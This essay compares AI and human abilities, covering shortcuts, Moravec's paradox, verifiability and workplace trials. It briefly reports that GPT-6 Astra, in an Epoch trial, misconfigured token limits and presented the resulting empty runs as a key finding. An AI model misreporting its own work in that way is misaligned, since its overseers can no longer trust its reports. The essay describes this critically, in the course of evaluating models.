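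Testing people under a machine's limits can greatly change how the two compare. An image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that a picture shows nothing. It sometimes labels a meaningless pattern with great confidence as an everyday object, which can make it seem to see nothing as we do. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and asked which of two labels a machine had given each one. People picked the machine's label about three-quarters of the time.

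The ARC-AGI-3 equivalent would be to give people each position as 4,096 colour codes instead of a picture, and to erase their memory of their own reasoning after every move. The average tester's score, which OpenAI estimated at 48%, would surely fall.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2025). They describe two opposite ways to judge a model unfairly. One is to assume that a failure always shows a missing competence, when the cause may be an extra demand of the task, too little room for computation, or another process in the network that interferes with the right one. For example, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests both its grammar and its ability to answer questions about grammar. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found in 2023 that models often appeared better at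 grammar when researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to a correct and an incorrect sentence.

The other mistake is to dismiss a success because the model used a method that people don't. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale that returns to 0 after 112. The network converted the numbers into rotations around a circle and combined them with trigonometry. The method works, even though nobody adds that way.

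Human advantages in a test are easy to overlook. In an earlier comparison of people and language models on deeply nested sentences, only the people had received training. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a short prompt with a few examples, which was less training than the people had received, large models did better than the people.

If any failure can be blamed on some outside factor, no test could ever show that an ability is missing. Such an explanation has to be testable: if the obstacle is removed without giving away the answer, performance should recover. Restoring GPT-6 Astra's memory improved its performance as predicted, but easing the length limit on the Tower of Hanoi did not do the same for the models of 2025.

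### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with an ability when it succeeded only by using a shortcut. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was right about 84% of the time. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showed in 2019 that it relied heavily on the words the two sentences shared. Given "The doctor near the actor danced", it typically accepted that the actor danced, because those three words appear side by side in the original. The standard test contained so few sentences of this kind that the shortcut barely lowered BERT's score.

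In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake, but the second required the player to push shapes into place, and the model kept clicking on the targets until it ran out of moves. The foundation behind the benchmark has also published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players.

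Models can also learn shortcuts for a whole benchmark. While solving a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the benchmark uses, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. If so, some of the rise in Gemini's scores on the older grid puzzles came from practice, and the rise is weaker evidence of how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

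A shortcut differs from an unusual but genuine method in the range of cases it handles. The network that adds by rotation gets the right answer for every pair of numbers, including those it never saw in training, whereas BERT's trick fails when word overlap is a misleading guide to meaning.

### The same standard for people

People make systematic mistakes too, and nobody infers that they lack intelligence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, one pair pointing outwards and the other inwards. One line looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both.

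The bat-and-ball problem needs only primary-school arithmetic, yet people who can certainly subtract get it wrong. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies of it with more than 72,000 participants and reported in 2023 that many people held on to the wrong answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Typically about one person in ten gets it right, and many choose E and 4. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox presented the same problem as a rule about who may drink beer, and about three-quarters of people correctly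 chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person.

Wason's card task shows that a person can have a competence and fail to use it when the wording changes, as happened to Claude with the car wash. But most adults fail the abstract version, so it is not an elementary task like those used to expose models' failures. Ishita Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found that language models, like people, do better on the task when the rule is realistic.

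The parallel has limits. People do badly when a problem is abstract and better when it resembles ordinary life, but the car wash problem is set in ordinary life, and most models still got it wrong. Human errors are also much the same from one person to the next. Psychologists have catalogued them for over a century, and designers of instruments and road signs can allow for them. Models' errors differ between companies' models and change with each release, so a catalogue of them soon goes out of date.

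Correction also works differently in people and models. Someone who has seen the two lines measured still sees the illusion but stops trusting it, and can remember that for life. A model that accepts a correction will usually make the same mistake in its next conversation, unless its harness has saved a note. But when developers train an error out of a model, they correct every copy at once.

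## Moravec's paradox and whether it explains the pattern

Moravec's paradox, the best-known explanation for why models and people fail in different places, is older than language models. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. The paradox seems to describe a model that can help with advanced mathematics but can't reliably count coffee mugs.

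Several of Moravec's contemporaries made related remarks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a point about introspection in 1986 when he wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised early researchers in his field for equating intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. They left out what four-year-olds do without trying, such as telling a cup from a chair. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up 35 years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", which is the version people usually repeat. Pinker's version covers every task, whereas Moravec was comparing perception and movement with a few kinds of reasoning.

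Moravec made an observation about the machines of his day, gave an evolutionary explanation for it, and predicted which tasks machines would master first. Any one of these claims could be right while the others are wrong.

### Chess computers and toy blocks

Moravec's observation was accurate. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their reasoning programs. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the programs reasoned about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had built two computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, though a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

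Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in very narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

These programs could reason only when someone had supplied all the relevant rules and facts. Moravec admitted that they had "no shred of common sense", and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. His observation therefore did not show that reasoning in general was easy for computers.

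### The evolutionary argument

Moravec's explanation has three premises:

1. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000, so the older skills are much better optimised.
2. People use highly optimised skills without effort, so these skills feel easy.
3. Highly optimised skills are hard to reproduce in a machine.

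He concluded that the skills that feel effortless are the hard ones to engineer.

The first premise is plausible for seeing and moving, but age alone doesn't make a skill well optimised. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives communication as a counterexample. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. An animal gains little from communicating well if the others around it communicate badly, so selection for better communication was weak.

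What evolution optimised also matters. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to record at one byte each. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times smaller. Genes therefore can't contain a finished ability to see or walk. They can specify how the brain is built and how it learns, and a child then learns the skill from experience. If that is right, the old skills are hard to copy partly because the brain's learning method needs few examples, and an engineer with a worse method might make up for it by using many more examples.

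The second premise is reasonable, but the argument relies on its converse. Even if every highly optimised skill feels effortless, an effortless skill need not be highly optimised by evolution, because practice also removes effort. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet literate adults read road signs without trying. Reading print was also one of the easier kinds of perception to automate. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that good programs could read most printed and typewritten text by the end of the 1980s.

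The third premise depends on what "hard" means. Moravec mostly meant that a task needs a lot of computing power, which he estimated from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

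The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec expected home computers to reach that before 2030. Erdil gives a range for the brain of 100 trillion to 10 quadrillion operations per second, and considers a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, similar in raw power. So the hardware arrived roughly on time, although an H100 is not a home computer. Robots that can do housework did not arrive with it, so a shortage of computing power was only part of the difficulty.

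Engineers also don't have to copy what evolution produced. Birds have flown for more than 100 million years, but aeroplanes carry people across oceans without flapping their wings.

### Moravec's forecasts

In his 1998 article, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computers' progress to a rising flood. Arithmetic and memorisation were the lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were the foothills, which the flood had just reached. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the mountain peaks, which he expected the flood to cover within another fifty years.

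Moravec was right that machines would prove theorems before they matched human hand-eye coordination. But he also placed social interaction among the hardest abilities to automate, and models could hold a fluent conversation years before any robot could tidy a kitchen. Social interaction involves more than conversation, but conversation is a large part of it.

Moravec had explained why physical skills were hard for machines, but he still underestimated the difficulty, and his dates for robots were much too early. In 1991 he predicted that general-purpose robots able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals would arrive between 2000 and 2010. He expected robots that could learn to follow in the 2010s, robots that could rehearse their actions in simulation in the 2020s, and robots that could reason in the 2030s. Meanwhile, he expected ordinary software to improve at reasoning without any help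 from robotics. In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) conceded that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not appeared, because the first machines attracted no customers, but he predicted them again. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale a few years later, but robots that could clean a bathroom did not.

### Erdil's version

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, keeps the evolutionary idea but adds data to it. He first compares the brain with a neural network. A person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, the brain has used 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations on learning. The leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computing and far more data. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would already have been superhuman, so the brain must have better methods, at least for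 some tasks.

Erdil expects these to be the tasks that were under strong selection and that evolution had time to improve. On other tasks, a machine can outperform people by training on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. He is therefore not surprised that fluent chatbots came before capable robots, because language is recent in evolutionary terms and text is plentiful.

He also offers a different explanation for why the old skills feel easy. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Evolution has left little variation in the skills it has optimized most, so nearly everybody walks about equally well, whereas one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. He therefore predicts that the bigger the gap between typical people and the best after equal training, the sooner machines should master the task, though he treats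 this gap as one signal among many.

In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to predict which work AI would take over first. He expected it to start with abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management, and to take over jobs such as car mechanic, plumber and surgeon later.

The forecast for mathematics has come true, and the one for software largely has too. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) says that around December 2025 the code from AI agents became so reliable that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected it. Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons still do their own work. Art and management are harder to judge, partly because there is no agreed way to score them.

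That is a good record, though the mathematical forecast was not very bold. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model that did far better than its predecessors on research-level mathematics. Most of these forecasts would also follow from the availability of data and automatic checking, without reference to evolution.

### The missing quadrants

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot one rating against the other. AI researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them. They don't mention tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, because these are too dull. Few work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because they make so little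 progress. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and machine abilities look like opposites.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. The ratings run from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

| Task | For people | For machines | Do researchers discuss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two pictures is brighter | 1 | 1 | No |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 2 | 2 | No |
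| Predict next month's share prices | 9 | 9 | No |
| Read an undeciphered script | 10 | 10 | No |
| Kick a ball around a park | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Multiply ten-digit numbers without paper | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| Play chess like a grandmaster | 10 | 2 | Yes |

Across all eight tasks, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is 0.01, so knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. For the four tasks that researchers discuss, the correlation is −0.98, where −1 would mean that one rating falls exactly as the other rises.

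Selection can therefore produce the popular version of the paradox even when there is no underlying pattern. It is harder to establish whether it did, because there is no complete list of tasks to sample from. Adding fifty trivial tasks to the table would make the correlation strongly positive, and adding fifty sports would make it negative.

*CogToM* (2026) covers many types of task, though all of them test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want or feel. It compares models' accuracy on each type with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. On most types the two figures were close, so models did better where the experts agreed more, which is the reverse of the paradox. But on some types the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while models scored 30% to 80%. On "percept" tasks the experts always agreed and models scored below 30%, which the paper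 attributes to Moravec's paradox. Tasks with that name usually involve working out what another person can see or hear, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's own perception is poor. Agreement between experts also measures how clear a question is more than how easy it is.

Narayanan's argument works well against Pinker's slogan but less well against Moravec. The robots took hours to pick up blocks, and considering other tasks doesn't change that. Early researchers had also assumed that a machine able to do the hard things would soon manage the easy ones, which is wrong even if there is no correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines.

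### Was superhuman reasoning a myth?

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. He suggests that it depends on older abilities, including common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines. If he is right, they can't also claim that reasoning is easy for machines.

He goes further, writing that much of his work rests on the idea that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth". As he sees it, programs have reasoned well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and badly in open ones such as law and scientific research. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately which moves won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. In medicine, even a machine that reasons well may be limited by what is known.

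Ten months later, AI had supplied a crucial step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. These results contradict "superhuman reasoning is a myth" as a general claim. A computer can check a proof, so one could call mathematics a closed domain too, but a research problem has no short list of legal moves, and much of the work is inventing intermediate results that nobody has stated.

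Narayanan's reasons have held up better than his conclusion. If the lack of automatic checking holds reasoning back, one would expect the first breakthrough in mathematics. We can infer little from the results about law, medicine or running a company, and Narayanan acknowledged that he might be wrong about reasoning and that a breakthrough could come at any time.

He had also pointed out that, if the paradox were true, AI would automate scientific research before folding clothes. This is roughly what is happening with mathematics. In March 2026, Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare* still described folding laundry as something robots simply can't do.

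### How well the paradox fits language models

The failures in visual perception fit Moravec's paradox best. Compared with people, models do worst on tests such as BabyVision, which covers skills that children have before they can read. The part of the paradox about movement doesn't apply, though, since a language model has no body.

Even within vision, Moravec's paradox fits the pattern only roughly. Models can name thousands of dog breeds and flower species yet lose track of a line in a tangle, although people use the same ancient visual system for both tasks. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when, as Narayanan points out, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became good at it.

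Moravec's paradox doesn't explain how models perform on language and common sense. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) listed "seeing, hearing, language and common sense reasoning" as the things computers did worst, and attributed this to the large parts of the nervous system devoted to them. Models now write fluently in dozens of languages and know that an antibiotic can't fix a bicycle. They still miss some obvious facts, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but the best model matched human raters on questions of that type.

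Erdil can answer that language evolved recently, so it should always have been easy for machines. But the theory predicts very little if anyone can reclassify language as a recent skill after machines have mastered it. Common sense is even harder to reclassify, because much of it concerns how objects and animals behave, which our ancestors had to know long before they could speak.

A more likely explanation is that models learned these things second-hand. People write down much of what they understand about objects and each other, and a network trained on that writing can learn a lot of it without going through the history that produced it.

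Moravec's paradox cannot explain failures on altered text puzzles. Decoding a cipher that shifts letters by two places is as recent a skill, in evolutionary terms, as decoding one that shifts them by three, yet GPT-4 could decode only the shift of three. The paradox also cannot explain why Bhatia's small network solved scrambled sliding puzzles but failed on nearly finished ones.

### Tasks that a machine can practise

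The main rival explanation starts from how developers train models. Karpathy (2025) argues in *Verifiability* that the best guide to which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was whether somebody could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, he argues, the best guide is whether a program can verify the result, because a model can then practise. To practise, the model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. Mathematics, code and puzzles meet these conditions. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge and common sense.

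The AI researcher Jason Wei puts the idea more strongly in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he claims that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check, whereas anyone can propose a new diet but finding out whether it works takes years. Wei says training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, many solutions can be checked at once, quickly and accurately, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed.

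Checking can't fully explain which tasks are easy for models, because they learned to write fluently by imitating trillions of words, without a program marking their sentences. In his 2026 talk, Karpathy therefore added a second condition, that AI companies care enough about the task to train on it. He attributes GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess largely to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data. On this account, a task becomes easy for a model when there are plenty of examples to imitate or a reliable way to mark its attempts, and when somebody chooses to use them.

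The evidence for this account suffers from the same selection effect that Narayanan found in the paradox. Wei supports his law by noting that AI has solved most benchmarks, but he also says that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, since others would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely build benchmarks for work that is hard to verify, they won't find out how well models do it.

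The explanation that models are good at what companies care about can also be made to fit any result after the fact. One can always assume that developers trained a model on the tasks it does well and not on the ones it does badly. Testing the explanation requires knowing what went into the training, which companies seldom publish. Verifiability is a matter of degree. Karpathy thinks that almost anything can be made checkable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of models judge a piece of writing.

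### Where the two accounts disagree

Evolutionary age and trainability predict the same result for many tasks, so those tasks can't show which explanation is better. Research mathematics, for example, is recent in evolutionary terms and its results can be checked, so both explanations predict that models will do well at it. The cases in the table are more informative, though two remain unresolved.

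| Task | Prediction from evolutionary age | Prediction from data and checking | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent conversation | Late, according to Moravec | Early, since text is plentiful | Early |
| Common and rare ciphers | Equally hard | Common ones first | Common ones first |
| Simple visual puzzles | Slow progress | Fast progress after training on them | Fast progress on some |
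| Writing a good novel | Early, according to Erdil | Late, since nobody can mark it automatically | Unclear |
| Folding laundry | Late | Late, until robots can practise cheaply | Late |

The visual puzzles help test Moravec's explanation because they use a skill that evolved long ago but have answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning made models almost perfect at simple jigsaws, though the skill may not carry over to photographs of real jigsaws. If the puzzles were hard because the skill is old, a little extra training should not have helped much.

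Novel writing would be a good test in the opposite direction. Erdil expected AI to master it early because the skill is recent, examples are plentiful and the best writers are far ahead of the rest. Karpathy, however, puts creative work among the tasks that lag. Models can produce a story in seconds, but its quality is a matter of opinion, and the lack of an agreed score also makes good writing hard to train for.

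Programming is a clearer case, because the same piece of code can be good in one respect and bad in another. Karpathy finds that code written by models usually works but is often bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organised. He also repeatedly tried to get models to simplify a small program of his as far as possible, and they couldn't. He suspects that training rewards code for passing tests but rewards elegance little or not at all. Writing working code and writing elegant code are equally recent skills in evolutionary terms, so their age can't explain why models are better at one than the other.

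### Robots

Robotics is the evidence people cite most often for Moravec's paradox, but at present both accounts predict slow progress there. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Steve Newman (2026) observes that there is still no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that the public can try. People mostly see demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

Some of the obstacles are physical, and even a robot with perfect intelligence would still need better hands. A human hand has about two dozen ways to bend and roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands bend in as many ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but Newman reports that these sensors can't yet withstand heavy use. No robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability of a human hand.

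Robots also lack data. Language models learned from a large share of all books and the web, but nobody has recorded hand movements on that scale. Physical practice is slow as well. In 2017 the chess program AlphaZero learned from about 44 million games against itself in nine hours. A robot that folded one shirt a minute, day and night, would need 84 years to make as many attempts, and someone would have to unfold the shirt each time. A thousand robots could do it in a month, so the problem is partly money. Simulations are faster, but they have to reproduce how cloth slips and bunches.

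The progress of driverless cars suggests, though not conclusively, that data matters. Driving depends on seeing and reacting, which are among the oldest skills, yet driverless cars reached the roads before robots could do housework. Narayanan considers them already much safer than human drivers. Driving doesn't require dexterous hands, and every journey by a human driver can supply examples to learn from. Even so, development has been slow, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

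We can test the two accounts against each other once companies have collected far more recordings of physical work. If robots then learn housework within a few years, a lack of practice was the main obstacle. If they still drop cups with a thousand times more data, evolution probably gave the brain some advantage that data can't easily replace. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that technologists have been predicting a turning point for robotics since late 2022. Narayanan calls it false comfort to conclude from repeated disappointments that robots will stay clumsy for decades, because computer vision also looked hopelessly hard until shortly before it worked.

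## What "expert level" implies for a person and for a model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. People read more into such a phrase than the test scores behind it, because they know what to expect of somebody with a doctorate. They usually infer two things:

1. Someone who can solve the hard problems in a field can solve the easy ones.
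2. Someone who passes the field's examinations can do its work.

The first is almost always true of people, and the second is true often enough for employers to rely on it, but neither has to be true of a model.

### Difficulty ordering

Test designers call a question hard if few people answer it correctly. When they arrange questions from easiest to hardest, most people get them right up to some point and wrong after it. In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman described the perfect case, in which you can tell from a person's total score exactly which questions they got right. The invented results below show how a model can break this pattern.

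| | Count four mugs | Add 47 and 85 | Solve a quadratic equation | Prove a new theorem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young child | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| School-leaver | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 3 |
| Mathematician | Right | Right | Right | Right | 4 |
| Model | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 3 |

The school-leaver and the model both answer three of the four questions correctly, but the school-leaver misses the hardest and the model misses the easiest. Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of right and wrong answers. If anyone who can answer a question can also answer all the easier ones, only five of those patterns are possible, one for each score from 0 to 4. An examiner who relies on this ordering can test a mathematician on theorems alone, but testing this model the same way would leave out the only question it gets wrong.

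Real people slip now and then, so in 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch replaced the sharp cut-off with a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the person's ability and d the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. If the two are equal, the person has an even chance. On a question four units easier the chance is 98%, and on one six units easier it is 99.8%. Someone who solves half the research problems they try should therefore hardly ever miscount four mugs.

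### Models with no safe questions

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models do better on easier tasks. They gave three families of models, including OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling letters, geography, science questions and rearranging information. Each kind included tasks from very easy to very hard.

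On average, models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder. But the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to stop worrying about errors. Larger and more heavily trained models improved mainly on the hard questions and still got some easy ones wrong. They were also less likely than older models to decline to answer, and instead gave plausible wrong answers that people checking them often accepted.

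The problem is much milder in those models' successors, but GPT-6.2 Astra still fails a few families of easy questions on Humanity's First Exam, even though OpenAI reports that its predecessor solved 98% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Some questions about pictures seem harder for these models than research mathematics. The finding about evasive answers no longer holds for every model, since Gemini 4 Carbon often declines to answer.

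Zhou and colleagues compared easy and hard versions of the same task, such as short and long sums. People who hear "PhD-level" generalize across different tasks, assuming that a model that can handle a proof in text can also read a table in a photograph. The human ranking of difficulty predicts a model's performance least dependably when the tasks differ this much.

### From the examination to the job

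Even in people, tests predict job performance only moderately. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined earlier reviews of the research and put the correlation between job knowledge tests and later performance at about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Professions allow for this, which is why new doctors spend years working under supervision after their exams.

Exams work as well as they do partly because human candidates also have abilities that nobody tests. A person who passes can normally remember yesterday's meeting, notice that a number looks wrong and ask when an instruction is unclear. A model might pass without being able to do any of this reliably. This is a good reason to agree with Riemer and Peter that using human ability tests to judge AI is "fundamentally misleading", at least for someone deciding whether to use the model for a job.

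The bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, is an early example. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated version. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) pointed out that the comparison group included many people who had already failed once. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would rank around the 48th percentile overall among people who passed, and around the 15th on the essays, which resemble a lawyer's work more than the multiple-choice questions do.

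In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that are better at law also reason better in general. They gave six models of GPT-4's generation and earlier 1,000 bar exam questions and 240 items from psychology, including Wason's card task, and concluded that gains in one carried over to the other only to a limited extent. With just six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

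### Eleven tasks from one office

Testing a model on the job itself avoids the inference, and Epoch AI has done this with its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial from October in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It got one attempt at each task, without human help.

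*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. They count this as failure, since a human would have had to revise or reject every piece of work. An exam gives marks for each correct answer, but a finished report usually has to get everything important right. If a task has ten independent requirements and a worker meets each one 93% of the time, about half of the worker's output still needs fixing.

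Some of the mistakes would be surprising in a person with the same mathematical ability. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a more cluttered chart than Epoch's designer, who drew a clean one, even though the model had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

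Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) covers a newer trial from November, which tested those two models and four others. None met the employee standard. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

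The models got less help in the October trial than a new employee gets in an office, where they can ask questions and revise a draft after feedback. Epoch had also removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The 65% figure therefore leaves out some of what the models can already do.

Freelance work shows a similar gap, though it is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index launched. It reports that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

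### Diagnosing patients on paper

A study of medical diagnosis had very different results. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
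| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians did better on typical cases than on baffling ones, as difficulty ordering predicts, but MAI-DxO did about equally well on both. Its lead was therefore largest on the cases they found hardest. It still led by 33 points on the typical cases, so a doctor who used it only for baffling ones, assuming it could add little elsewhere, would miss that advantage.

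The task in the study was much closer to a doctor's job than a multiple-choice exam was, because the system had to decide what to find out. But a physician also has to examine the patient, notice what the patient leaves out and manage the treatment afterwards. The physicians in the study were also generalists, who would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist.

The two results fit Karpathy's idea that models improve fastest where a program can check the outcome, because a diagnosis has an established right answer and Epoch's charts and research plans don't.

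### Choosing what is worth doing

Part of a researcher's expertise is judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with *TASTE*, in which a model picks the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 points, so the best model was less than two standard errors above chance.

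Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that two other recent models were close to chance. With so few pairs, guessing is about as likely to produce a score slightly below 50% as one slightly above it, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score doesn't mean that it prefers bad research. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would have led to useful results.

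A similarly named test gives the opposite ranking. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads on TasteVal, which is meant to measure taste in experimental research. Mowshowitz adds that TasteVal may instead test experimental design, that another critic sees serious problems in it, and that leaked answers might have raised the score. "Research taste" may well be several abilities, and neither test is good enough to establish how much of any of them Astra has.

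Other evidence supports the conclusion of *TASTE*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added tasks requiring judgment to its tests in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

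Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) describes the same kind of weakness in Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It covered all 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick found no major errors. But its first version was joyless, and its next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but it didn't detect any of them until Mollick pointed them out. He says he can't always tell whether such a failure comes from the model's poor taste or his own vague request.

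### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

Most professionals work with a model rather than hand over the whole job, so much depends on whether they can tell when to trust it. Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues (2023) tested this with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the field experiment behind the term "jagged frontier". They first measured the consultants' individual performance without AI, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

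About half of the consultants worked on a task inside the frontier, which was to develop a new shoe in 18 steps that included proposing ideas, choosing a market and writing publicity. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

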